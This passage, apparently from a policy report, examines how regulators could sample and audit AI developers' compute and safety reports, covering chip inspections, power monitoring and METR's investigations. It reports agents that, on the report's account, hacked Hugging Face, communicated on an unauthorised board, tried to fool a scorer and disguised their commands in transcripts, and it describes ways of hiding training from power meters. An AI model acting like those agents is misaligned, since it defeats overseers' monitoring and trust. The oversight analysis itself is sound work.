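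A rare lie is no easier to find by sampling statements within a report than by sampling developers. Suppose a developer's report contains 50 statements and one is deliberately false. An auditor who checks 15 at random has a 30% chance of choosing it, the same as the chance of choosing any given developer when checking three out of ten. The regulator can improve the odds by dividing the statements into groups before sampling. It could check every statement about dangerous abilities, safeguards and compute thresholds, and sample the rest. It could then combine the two sets of results as the solvent agency combined its targeted and random audits.

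### Why 300 statements can be worth only 51

False statements in the same report often share a cause. If a team set up its testing software badly, a dozen scores could be wrong. A mistaken utilisation figure could make the reported compute wrong for every stage of training. A company that decided to hide a problem might alter every passage that mentions it.

Checking 50 statements in one report therefore tells the regulator less about reports in general than checking one statement in each of 50 reports. Statisticians measure the difference with the correlation ρ between statements in the same report. It is zero if finding one error makes another error in that report no more likely than elsewhere. It is one if every report is either entirely right or entirely wrong. When an auditor checks n statements in total, with m from each report, they are worth about

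n / ( 1 + (m − 1)ρ )

independent statements. Suppose the regulator draws six reports from a large number and checks all 50 statements in each, 300 in total. With a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9, so the 300 statements are worth about 51 independent ones.

| Correlation within a report | What 300 statements are worth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 300 |
| 0.01 | 201 |
| 0.1 | 51 |
| 0.3 | 19 |
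| 1 | 6 |

If 5% of statements are wrong, 300 independent statements would give a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points. With a correlation of 0.1, the margin would be about 6 points, so an analyst who ignored the correlation would overstate the audit's precision by a factor of more than two. The audit of HIV clinics' records has the same problem, because its 8,919 entries came from only 65 patients. If the correlation within a patient's record were 0.1, those entries would be as informative as about 610 independent ones.

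The regulator can reduce this loss by spreading its checks over more reports. If it checked 300 statements by taking five from each of 60 reports, they would give about as much information as 214 independent statements. With only ten developers, there may not be 60 reports, though developers could supply some of them by reporting more than once a year. Illinois, for instance, requires large developers to summarise their assessments of risks from internal use every three months, unless they specify another reasonable schedule. But errors in reports by the same company will often share causes too, so the regulator learns less from four quarterly reports by one developer than from one report by each of four developers.

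If the regulator wants to know only how accurate this year's ten reports are, it should check some statements in all of them. With 5% of statements wrong and a correlation of 0.1, checking every statement in six of the ten reports would give a margin of error of about 3.8 points. The same number of checks, spread over 30 statements in each of the ten reports, would give a margin of about 1.5 points, because differences between developers would no longer add to the sampling error.

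That smaller margin applies only to these ten reports. If the regulator uses them to predict the accuracy of future reports, the shared causes matter again, and the 300 statements provide only as much information as about 77 independent ones. The regulator also has to estimate the correlation from its own audits, which it can do only roughly with ten reports. In its first year it would be wise to plan for a high correlation, since a guess that is too low would make its results look more certain than they are.

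## Could sampling verify reports of training compute?

A developer may report a false figure for a model's training compute, or it may train another model and not report it. Suppose a developer reports a single training run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An auditor with that run's logs can recalculate the figure, but those logs won't include a second run in another data centre. To find the second run, the auditor needs a list that the developer didn't write, just as GAO needed the election database to find contributions that lobbyists had left out.

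Researchers have proposed several such lists, including registers of chips and records of data-centre traffic. Most of the proposals are meant for international agreements, under which governments would check each other's AI projects and expect determined cheating. A domestic regulator could use the same statistics and could also demand documents and impose fines.

### Inspecting a random sample of chips

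The first full sampling design came from Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla is a language model). It works as follows:

1. At random moments, each AI chip saves a snapshot of the model weights in its memory, meaning the numbers that the model has learned so far. It also records a hash of the snapshot, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data.
2. The chips' owner keeps a record of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate copies of the model. It tells the inspectors which run produced each snapshot.
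3. Inspectors draw chips at random from a register of all chips. They check each chip's serial number, read its hashes and look for signs of tampering.
4. A computer that both sides trust re-runs short stretches of the recorded training, to confirm that the record really leads to the snapshot. The inspectors can then work out the run's compute from the record.

A large training run uses many chips, and inspectors need to find only one of them. The number of chips to inspect in each period is

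s ≥ [ log(1 − p) / log( 1 − (H / (aTC)) × (1 − e^(−f·Tₘ)) ) ] × Tₘ / T

where

- p is the chance of catching the run
- H is the size of the run in FLOP
- a is the number of operations one chip can perform in a day
- T is the length of the run in days
- C is the number of chips the owner has
- f is the average number of snapshots per chip per day
- Tₘ is the length of an inspection period in days.

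The run needs at least H/(aT) chips, so a randomly chosen chip has a chance of H/(aTC) of being one of them. The chip must also have saved a snapshot, and the chance that it saved at least one during the period is 1 − e^(−f·Tₘ). Multiplying these chances gives the chance that a single inspection detects the run. The ratio of logarithms converts that chance into a number of inspections, by the same reasoning that gave 59 audits for a 95% chance of catching a wrong report. The last factor spreads the inspections over the length of the run.

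An owner of 100,000 chips could use some of them for a training run of 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the EU's threshold. Shavit assumes that each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, about the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ a day. To finish in 365 days, the run would need 314 chips, or 0.314% of the total. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, it has a 95% chance of saving at least one in a 30-day period. Each inspection therefore has a 0.298% chance of exposing the run, and inspectors would need 771 inspections a year, or about 64 every 30 days, to have a 90% chance of catching it.

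Shavit's table of examples also gives 771. Its caption describes a 30-day run, but the figures fit a 365-day run with inspections every 30 days. A 30-day run would need many more chips at once, and the formula would give about 758, a small difference.

| Size of run (FLOP) | Chips needed to finish in a year | Inspections a year, 100,000 chips | Inspections a year, 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
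| 3.14 × 10²³ (OpenAI's GPT-3) | 10 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 314 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.27 × 10²⁶ | 4,030 | 60 | 6,020 |

The number of inspections needed to find a training run of a given size grows with the total number of chips, whereas the sample needed to estimate an error rate barely depends on the size of a large population. If there are a hundred times as many chips, the same run uses a hundredth of its previous share of them, and inspectors need about a hundred times as many inspections. Faster chips also increase the number of inspections because a run needs fewer chips. Shavit estimated that monitoring 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, for runs of about 10²⁵ FLOP would take 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency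 (IAEA) had for nuclear sites in 2021.

The figure of 771 is too high in one respect and too low in two others:

- It assumes that chips always run at peak speed. At 40% utilisation, the run would need 785 chips, and about 308 inspections would be enough.
- It assumes that an inspector who examines the right chip always recognises the evidence. With a detection rate of 60%, the number rises to about 1,285.
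- It promises a 90% chance only for runs of at least 2H, here about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A snapshot from the first H operations proves nothing, since the developer might have stopped there. To catch runs of 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP with the same confidence, inspectors would have to halve H, which roughly doubles the inspections to 1,540.

Inspectors also have to visit many data centres. Visiting only ten of 100 and examining 77 chips in each would be cheaper, but if the whole run took place in a single data centre, they would have a 90% chance of missing it. Checking 300 statements from only six safety reports has the same problem. Shavit suggests owners could instead send the selected chips to a neutral site, which would also keep inspectors out of secret facilities.

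The same inspections could estimate an error rate. If eight of the 771 chips held snapshots that matched no declared run, the estimate would be about 1% of chips, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.4% to 2%. Even 1% of 100,000 chips, running at 40% of their peak for a year, could perform 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, enough to take a model over the EU threshold.

### Which of its assumptions hold in 2026?

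Shavit's design needs a complete register of chips, and he thought governments could build one. Fewer than two dozen factories could make suitable chips in 2023, so a group of governments could count the chips as they left each factory and track every chip to its owner. But factories had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips by then, and he warned that governments might be unable to find many of those. None of the four reporting laws in the EU, California, New York and Illinois appears to create such a register.

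The logging assumption does not hold, because the tamper-resistant monitoring software this kind of scheme depends on does not yet exist, according to *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026). Without trustworthy snapshots, even an inspector who picks the right chip may find nothing on it. Shavit also acknowledged that some owners use these chips for other heavy computing, such as climate models, and that inspectors had no simple way to tell which chips were exempt.

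No one could reliably prove that a training record was genuine, either. Shavit built on "proof of learning", in which a developer lets someone repeat parts of the training as evidence that it trained the model. Other researchers had already found ways to fake such proofs, and Shavit left a secure version as an open problem.

The assumption that the most advanced models need very large training runs on specialised chips has held up best, since the compute used to train the largest models has kept growing. But if the legal threshold stays at 10²⁵ FLOP, inspectors will be looking for training runs that use ever smaller fractions of the world's chips.

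### Re-running a sample of the declared work

An auditor can check a declared training run by repeating parts of it. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AFTUNE, a system for customers who pay a cloud company to fine-tune a model, or train it further on their own data. These customers never see the model's weights and can't otherwise tell whether the company did the work.

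AFTUNE divides training into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model for a few steps. During training, the company sends the customer a hash of the numbers at the edges of each block. The customer later chooses some blocks at random, and the company re-runs them inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor whose results its owner can't alter. The sealed processor compares the new results with the recorded ones, allowing for small rounding differences. The company commits to its hashes before it knows which blocks the customer will choose, so it can't correct only those blocks.

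Suppose a company altered 10% of 1,000 blocks and the customer checks ten. The chance of catching at least one altered block is

1 − 0.9¹⁰

or about 65%. Checking 29 blocks raises it to 95%. If the company altered only one block, ten checks would have a 1% chance of finding it.

A regulator could adapt this method to check a compute figure. The end of each block has to match the start of the next, so a full record accounts for every step from the untrained model to the finished one. If a developer left out steps to make the run look smaller, re-running a block with missing steps would not reproduce its recorded end.

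Repeating even 1% of a frontier model's training run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP takes 5 × 10²³ FLOP, more than the entire training of GPT-3. Dividing the run into smaller blocks greatly reduces the compute needed for each check. With 1,000 blocks, 29 checks repeat 2.9% of the run, but with 100,000 blocks they repeat only 0.029%. Either way, they have a 95% chance of finding an alteration that affects a tenth of the blocks. But with smaller blocks, the developer has to calculate more hashes and store more intermediate results.

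Cryptographic proofs would avoid re-running anything, but they are far slower. Jin and colleagues cite a system that can add 15 minutes to generating a single token with a 13-billion-parameter model.

AFTUNE's customers know what the company should have done because they supply the data and settings themselves. A regulator would have to get this information from the developer, which may regard it as a trade secret. Even re-running every block would confirm only that the declared work took place, and the developer could have trained another model on other chips.

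### Network records as the sampling frame

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes building the sampling frame from a data centre's network traffic instead of the developer's own list of computing jobs. A device on every cable between the data centre and the outside world would hash everything that passes through. The verifier would keep the hashes and their arrival times, while the operator would keep the data.

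The verifier could later pick hashes at random and ask for the data behind them. The operator would send the data to a secure facility, where computers would check that it matches the hash and that the declared job produces it. The verifier would see only the result, so the operator's secrets would stay private. A missing or altered record would be obvious, because the verifier already holds its hash.

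Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if an operator misreported 0.1% of records, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one of them. The number of checks needed doesn't depend on how much traffic the data centre handles. But traffic records can represent very different amounts of compute. One might be a chatbot's reply that took a fraction of a second to compute, while another might carry part of a model that took months to train. A regulator verifying compute should therefore use stratified sampling, with higher rates for records that could represent large jobs.

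The proposed device aims to stop an operator from getting the results of hidden computation out unnoticed, but it doesn't detect the computation directly. It relies on physical monitoring to ensure that there are no other connections, and the design doesn't address undeclared chips elsewhere. It would therefore provide a nearly complete sampling frame for a single data centre, but not for all of a developer's computation.

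Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could develop a demonstration device in a few months. But their paper is a design and feasibility study, and it leaves out the later stage in which someone re-runs the jobs. That stage is difficult because AI chips don't always produce the same output twice.

### Can electricity use show which sites to inspect?

Training uses electricity differently from inference, which is the work of answering users' requests. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and pause about once a second to exchange results, so the power draw rises and falls in a regular pattern. A regulator could use this pattern as an outlier trigger, sending inspectors if an operator says that a data centre only runs inference but its power draw looks like training.

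*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested whether training can be detected from a whole facility's power readings, using simulated data. The method, also used in sonar and astronomy, tracks a rhythm that speeds up and slows down. When the facility's operator wasn't trying to hide training, the method detected at least 96% of five-minute recordings of training, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter could be fairly simple, but it had to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33%.

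A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so a false-alarm rate of 1% per period would produce nearly three false alarms a day at a data centre with no hidden training run. The team therefore combined the evidence over a whole day. In 2,000 simulated days without a hidden training run, this test produced three false alarms.

The team also tested the method against operators who tried to disguise their training. The most effective disguise hid up to 73% of five-minute readings, but the combined test still caught 87% of those runs within a day. In experiments with a very small model, the disguises that worked best also increased the compute needed to reach the same result by 93% to 267%. Nobody has shown that frontier models would need a similar increase in compute, or tested the method on power readings from a real data centre.

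In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor around the supply cable of a single Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip was idle, running inference, training or doing other work. He then fitted a model only to the permitted work, inference and idling, and had it flag anything that looked different. Earlier studies had taught models to recognise training from examples. According to Kimpson, two of these studies reached 97% and 98% accuracy, but detection fell below 50% for some ways of disguising training that the models hadn't seen.

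His model flagged at least 99.9% of five-second readings from hidden training. When run continuously, it caught all 188 hidden episodes, with a typical delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. Almost all of that time was idle. The monitor raised no false alarms during ordinary inference, but it watched less than half an hour of it, too little to rule out a rate of up to 6.3 an hour. Even one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean about 1,860 an hour across the 16,384 chips behind Llama 3.1 405B, so a regulator would need a much lower rate or a way to combine the signals.

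The monitor also depends on trustworthy recordings of the permitted work. When the recordings left out idle time, the monitor raised an alarm during 99.97% of idle periods, so the mistake was easy to notice. When they contained unauthorized training, the monitor could miss hidden training and seem to be working normally. Kimpson therefore recommends that the verifier witness the recordings, make them over several days, and regularly test the monitor with known examples of training. As with errors planted to test inspectors, catching the known examples doesn't show that the monitor would catch less obvious ones.

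An alarm from this monitor means only that the chip did something undeclared, and the alarm went off almost constantly during harmless non-AI work. The facility meter responds to any load with a similar rhythm and can't distinguish permitted training from forbidden training. The alarm would be of little use at a site where the developer openly trains models, because the regulator already knows that training is going on and wants to know how much.

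Auditors can't answer that question precisely from total energy use either. In their paper on covert compute, Kimpson and colleagues measured how much hidden computation even a perfect power meter could not rule out on Nvidia A100 chips. In the worst case, it was 116% of the chip's computing capacity over the same period. The share can exceed 100% because hidden work might use a simpler number format that the chip processes faster. In a demonstration, they hid work equal to 41% of capacity without using more energy than the declared work could have explained.

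The measurement is this imprecise because the energy needed for one operation varied about 25-fold, depending on the number format and the data. A verifier that knows more can narrow the range. With all the extra restrictions the team considered applied together, the worst case fell to 5.9%. But some of these require readings of the chip's clock speed that no verifier can yet obtain, and others are assumptions about what kind of work an operator would hide. The calculation also assumes that the declared work really ran, which someone would have to check another way, such as by re-running a sample.

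A cluster of 16,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, could perform at most 1.24 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. The team hasn't established that its results for single chips apply to a whole cluster, but if they do, 5.9% of that total would be 7.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Even under the most favourable assumptions, the meter could miss a training run almost as large as the EU threshold.

Power readings are therefore better for choosing which sites to inspect than for estimating compute. As with any method that flags outliers, the regulator should also inspect a random sample of unflagged sites.

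### Cheaper checks for a domestic regulator

A national regulator can do useful checks without putting anything in a data centre. If a developer rents its chips, the cloud company's bill shows how many it used and for how long. Suppose the bill covers the same 16,000 chips for 90 days, or 34.6 million chip-hours. Dividing the developer's reported compute by the 1.24 × 10²⁶ operations that the chips could have performed gives the utilisation that the report implies:

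| Reported compute (FLOP) | Implied utilisation | What the regulator might do |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁵ | 40% | Accept the figure for now |
| 2 × 10²⁵ | 16% | Ask what else the chips were doing |
| 9.5 × 10²⁴ | 8% | Audit the run, especially as the figure is just below the EU threshold |
| 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 105% | Reject the figure or the bill, since they can't both be right |

Utilisation is typically between 20% and 60%, so this check is good for flagging outliers. It can't enforce the European Commission's 30% margin, because a developer that achieved 50% utilisation could report half of its compute and still appear to have an ordinary 25%. Low utilisation can also have innocent causes, such as experiments or repairs. The regulator should get the bill from the cloud company rather than the developer. If they are the same firm, the regulator has to look for a record from a third party, such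 as the electricity supplier.

Chip purchases give a rough upper limit on what a developer could have left undeclared. Suppose sales records show that a developer owned 50,000 chips all year, and its only reported training run used 16,000 of them for 90 days. The run accounts for 8% of the available chip-days. Most of the rest probably went on serving customers and on research, so the gap is not evidence of a hidden run. But the regulator could require a yearly statement of how the developer divided its chip time, and auditors could check it against the job records for randomly chosen weeks and groups of chips. Sales records miss rented, second-hand and smuggled chips, so the regulator would also need the cloud companies' customer lists.

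Independent researchers also estimate models' training compute from public information, and a regulator could compare these estimates with the figures developers report at almost no cost. Because the researchers have to guess some of the inputs, only large gaps would justify an audit. The regulator should also check what each estimate is based on. If the researchers relied on the developer's statements about its chips or the model's size, the two figures could agree and both be wrong.

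| Check | Is the declared figure right? | Is anything undeclared? | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bills and purchase records | Roughly | Partly, if the records come from someone else | Usable now, given legal access |
| Outside estimates | Very roughly | Only for models that outsiders know about | Usable now |
| Re-running blocks | Yes, if the developer kept full records | No | Working system for fine-tuning |
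| Network records | Indirectly | Within one data centre | Design only |
| Power and current | No | Possibly, at sites that declare no training | Simulations and tests on single chips |
| Random chip inspections | Yes, if the chips keep reliable logs | Yes, for every chip on the register | Logging software doesn't exist |

Many of these checks support each other. A regulator could compare every report with bills and purchase records, and re-run blocks both from a random sample of the declared runs and from any report whose figures don't match those records.

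### How ready are the international proposals?

The proposals differ most over whether to trust the chips. Shavit would put the logging software on them and use physical inspections to catch tampering. He argued that chipmakers could start early, since many of the features needed are good security practice anyway. Cankaya and colleagues doubt that two rival governments could agree to trust any single processor. They cite a survey of chip verification methods that concluded no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Their design instead splits the light in the optical cables, so each side can watch what the other's equipment receives.

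Advocates of power meters also want to avoid trusting the chips. They favour meters because a verifier can install and guard one at an existing data centre. In their facility study, Kimpson and colleagues conclude that a modest meter can make hidden training both detectable and expensive. In their other paper, the same three researchers conclude that power alone limits hidden compute only weakly. The conclusions are compatible, because detecting training is easier than measuring how much is happening. But citing only the first would give a regulator too much confidence in its ability to check compute reports.

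Researchers also disagree about how a verifier should learn what permitted work looks like. Kimpson recorded it on the same chip that he later monitored, which would require temporary access to the operator's hardware. He notes that Baker and colleagues proposed in 2025 to record it on the verifier's own chips. That would be harder for the operator to interfere with, but it works only if different chips give matching signals. Scher and Thiergart, who proposed monitoring whole clusters this way, assumed an adversary with a nation's resources. Kimpson tested a much easier case, with one chip, a small model and disguises that didn't adapt to his monitor.

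How ready a method is therefore depends on whom it has to catch. Shavit thought that remote reports from the chips might be enough to deter most owners, and he added physical inspections mainly because some governments could break the chips' security. A regulator that oversees ten companies and can question all their employees and suppliers under oath might accept weaker technical safeguards. It would still need to know where the companies' chips are. Shavit considered that problem manageable, while Cankaya and colleagues leave it out of their design. Until someone solves it, a developer could pass every check at its known data centres and train an undeclared model elsewhere.

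## Could sampling verify safety reports?

A compute report has one main figure for each model, but a safety report can contain hundreds of statements, and an auditor can't check them all in the same way. She can recompute some results, such as a model's score on a hacking test. Other statements describe procedures, which she can check against records. For example, if outside experts tested a model for two weeks before its release, there should be contracts, emails and access logs. The hardest statements to check are judgements, such as "the risk is low".

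### Sorting real statements

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) when they hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigate what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) includes many of OpenAI's statements about the incident. The table sorts seven of these statements and five that Anthropic made about its risks and outsiders' access.

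| Statement | Kind | How an auditor could check it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: one part of a software server held at least 95% of the messages that agents exchanged there without permission | Recomputable | Count the messages in every part |
| OpenAI: a search for signs of the break-in selected the first transcripts it shared | Recomputable | Repeat the search |
| OpenAI: it copied the agents' message board on 20 July | Record | File logs |
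| OpenAI: the transcripts it shared were unredacted | Record | Compare them with the originals |
| OpenAI: it deactivated and encrypted the main model involved | Record | Access logs |
| OpenAI: agents compromised its own infrastructure between 13 and 19 July | Record | Security logs |
| OpenAI: working out when each agent took each action was not feasible in the time available | Judgement | Try it |
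| Anthropic: six METR employees have company hardware, office space and internal tools | Record | Equipment and account records |
| Anthropic: their tools are broadly comparable to those of its own risk assessors | Part record, part judgement | Compare permissions, then decide what is "comparable" |
| Anthropic: catastrophic risk from the models it had on 15 July was low | Judgement | Review the evidence and argument |
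| Anthropic: it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration by AI | Judgement | Review the evidence and argument |
| Anthropic: its redactions aim to remove information that could speed up other developers | Judgement | Read the redacted passages |

METR checked some of OpenAI's statements. It noticed no sign of redaction in the transcripts, and it found the 95% figure consistent with what it had seen, though it didn't investigate this carefully. It also estimated the times of the agents' actions and tested its estimates against exact times that OpenAI had retrieved for 20 of those actions. OpenAI's statement about feasibility may still have been reasonable at the time.

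A system card would contain more recomputable statements than this table because developers use system cards to publish test scores.

### Why judgements have no error rate

An auditor can compare a reported test score with the correct one, but she can't look up the true risk of a catastrophe. She can't learn it by waiting to see what happens either, because a model with a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe will usually cause none.

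Anthropic's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" shows how hard it is to call a judgement wrong. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The speed-up must also plausibly come from AI rather than from more computing power. An auditor could calculate a rate of progress from test scores, but she would have to judge which earlier period to compare it with and what caused the change. Anthropic wrote in a share-listing document that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but speaks for herself, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

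Counting this disagreement as an error would make the error rate depend on which auditor the regulator hired. The auditor should instead record whether the cited evidence exists, whether the developer ignored contrary evidence, and whether she agrees with the conclusion. An error rate can cover the procedures and the results that an auditor can recompute, and a written opinion can cover the rest.

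### A plan for one report

Suppose a safety report contains 400 checkable statements, of which 20 are wrong. An auditor who checks 55 at random has a 95% chance of selecting at least one wrong statement. If she recognises only 60% of the errors in the statements she checks, she would need to check about 92 for the same chance of finding one.

The auditor needs to settle the list of statements before she draws the sample. A sentence that gives scores on two tests contains two statements, and deciding how to count them after finding an error can change the error rate. She also needs a tolerance for test scores. If a model averages 70% on a 200-question test, chance alone could easily make two runs differ by several percentage points, and in the worst case by about nine.

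The auditor would probably miss a single false statement, because 55 checks have only a 14% chance of including it. So she should also check every statement that the decision to release the model depends on. If the developer released the model because it scored below a limit on three tests and a filter blocked dangerous requests, she would check those three scores, the filter's measured success rate and the record of the decision.

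Say there are 40 such statements. The auditor checks all of them and finds two wrong, then checks a random 55 of the other 360 and finds three wrong. Her estimate is

2 + 3 × 360/55 ≈ 22 wrong statements

or about 5.4% of the 400. An exact 95% interval runs from 7 to 53 wrong statements, or 1.8% to 13%. Ninety-five checks are enough to show that the report has errors, but not to rank it reliably against another developer's report.

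Finding a signed approval might take half an hour, while repeating a difficult test might take an eight-hour day, 16 times as long. If errors are equally common in both, an auditor using the square-root rule, which makes the sampling rate inversely proportional to the square root of the time per check, would sample tests at a quarter of the rate for records.

### Finding what the report leaves out

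To find a bad test result that the developer left out of the report, the auditor needs a different sampling frame, such as the developer's full list of tests run and incidents logged. She can draw entries from the list at random and look for each one in the report.

Suppose a developer ran 150 tests and reported 120. If the auditor draws 20 at random from the full list, she will find about four that are missing from the report. Some omissions may be harmless, such as a test that crashed or repeated another, so the regulator has to say beforehand which results a developer must report. The bigger problem is that the developer controls the list and could delete the five worst results from both the list and the report.

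METR ran a similar check on the transcripts of the Hugging Face incident. It drew 100 random messages from the agents' message board and looked for the action in the transcripts that posted each one. It concluded that the agents in its transcripts had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages, although some transcripts were incomplete. The test was a good one because the message board was a separate record from the transcripts. But both records came from OpenAI, and the agents had also communicated in other places.

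Other evidence can help check a developer's list. Outside testers keep their own records, computing logs may show tests that nobody reported, and victims of an incident may come forward. A lawsuit can also produce a second list of incidents. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California has sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face hack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". An auditor could compare those 80 with OpenAI's incident log, though no court has yet tested the allegation.

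A developer can also omit a whole model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls one version of this "portfolio blindness", in which an audit covers a company's best-behaved system and misses a riskier one. The main model in the Hugging Face hack was internal to OpenAI, so a report on the company's public models could have been correct in every statement and still told readers nothing about that model.

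### How much access does an auditor need?

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much confidence an audit can support. At higher levels, auditors need more access and rely less on the developer's word. The table gives their estimates from January 2026. They describe the cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Main access | What it could still miss | When feasible | Rough cost |
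|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1: weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Skills that are hard to draw out, and any deliberate concealment | Now | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2: months | Samples of training and test logs, compute records, decision records and staff interviews | Problems in unsampled areas, hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment | $1 million or more |
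| AAL-3: several years | Everything about all models, continuous monitoring and the right to examine any decision | Tampering with the monitoring, or collusion between several parties | Possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4: continuous | Tamper-evident logs, unannounced inspections and several independent audit teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

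The paper describes AAL-3 and AAL-4 as not yet feasible, and its dates for them assume large investments soon. It recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Several of its authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which carry out such assessments, so they have an interest in demand for audits. The paper still seems candid about the limits of what each level can show. It says that AAL-1 audits fall short of what some other industries would call an audit.

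An auditor with access only to the model can recompute test scores and look for dangerous abilities that the developer missed. She can't tell whether the developer followed its release procedure. She also can't be sure she tested the model the public uses, since the developer could supply another version or change a filter afterwards. At AAL-2, auditors would check for a match by comparing statistical "signatures" of the tested and public models' outputs.

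An auditor can use documents and interviews to verify procedures. She can read the release checklist, see who approved an exception and ask staff whether the committee really met. These checks can expose careless work or selective reporting of favourable results, but they are unlikely to expose a developer that has prepared false records and persuaded its staff to support them.

An auditor needs access to the developer's internal systems to look for things that nobody mentioned. At AAL-3, auditors would track how the developer uses its computing power to confirm that it hadn't done any large undeclared training runs. Much of the technology for this, such as the chip logs Shavit proposed, doesn't exist yet.

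An AAL-2 audit assumes that the areas sampled are representative and that the developer isn't actively deceiving the auditor. Random selection can justify the first assumption if the auditor draws from a complete list, but it can't justify the second.

### An audit after an incident

Brundage and colleagues recommend extra audits after events such as a major release or a serious incident. METR's Hugging Face investigation was an audit of this kind. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but OpenAI invited them back twice and they worked there for six days in all. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

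METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, such as which models had taken part, how the agents had reasoned and whether they had concealed their actions. OpenAI requested the seventh question, whether the test had contributed to the misbehaviour. METR didn't examine OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach or the company's own investigation.

OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other, but METR found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Many had received impossible hacking tasks and were looking for a way to fool the automated scorer. The attack seemed mainly intended to find out how the scorer worked.

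METR's first data set worked like an outlier trigger, because OpenAI had searched for signs of the break-in to select the transcripts, about 285 in all. METR could use them to study the attack but not to estimate what share of agents had joined it. OpenAI later supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them duplicates, from agents that a broader search had linked to the message board. METR reports that the return visits greatly improved its understanding and led it to revise its report significantly.

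The investigation had other limits. METR couldn't question the main model, search OpenAI's systems directly or read more than a thousand very long transcripts by hand. It relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to read them. One agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR couldn't rule out that some agents had deliberately misled it.

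Some of the evidence was also false, because agents had disguised the commands they ran in over 7% of the transcripts, though METR saw only small, obvious tests of this trick. In most audits only the filer has a reason to falsify records, but here the AI system under investigation had one too.

OpenAI could redact non-public information from the published report. METR said that, except where it noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR also said it had worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this worry affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but it stood by its main conclusions. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledged that a fuller investigation of such an incident, including its root causes, could take weeks or months.

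### Outside reviews of a risk report

METR has also reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. For the *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared a private version of its August report and extensive internal data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its own early-warning threshold. A regulator could use this opinion but couldn't count it as one error in a known number of statements.

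Readers can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a companion study, states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions as a way to avoid giving rivals a "roadmap" for faster progress, but accepted that they made METR's work harder for others to check.

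Reviews can improve a report before anyone else reads it. In a 2025 pilot, METR read drafts of an Anthropic risk report and asked for more evidence, which led to several revisions of both the report and the review. A regulator that wants to know how accurately developers report without outside help would therefore have to keep the first draft, as with the amended lobbying reports.

Auditors should also list the evidence they used, so that readers can judge how deep the review went. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers Anthropic's February 2026 report, drew on a draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions and five passages missing from the report's public version.

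### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to let independent evaluators work inside them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun work with "employee-like access". According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, METR can publish its assessments without prior approval, and Anthropic can redact only limited categories of information, such as customer data and some details of model design. METR may also describe any redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

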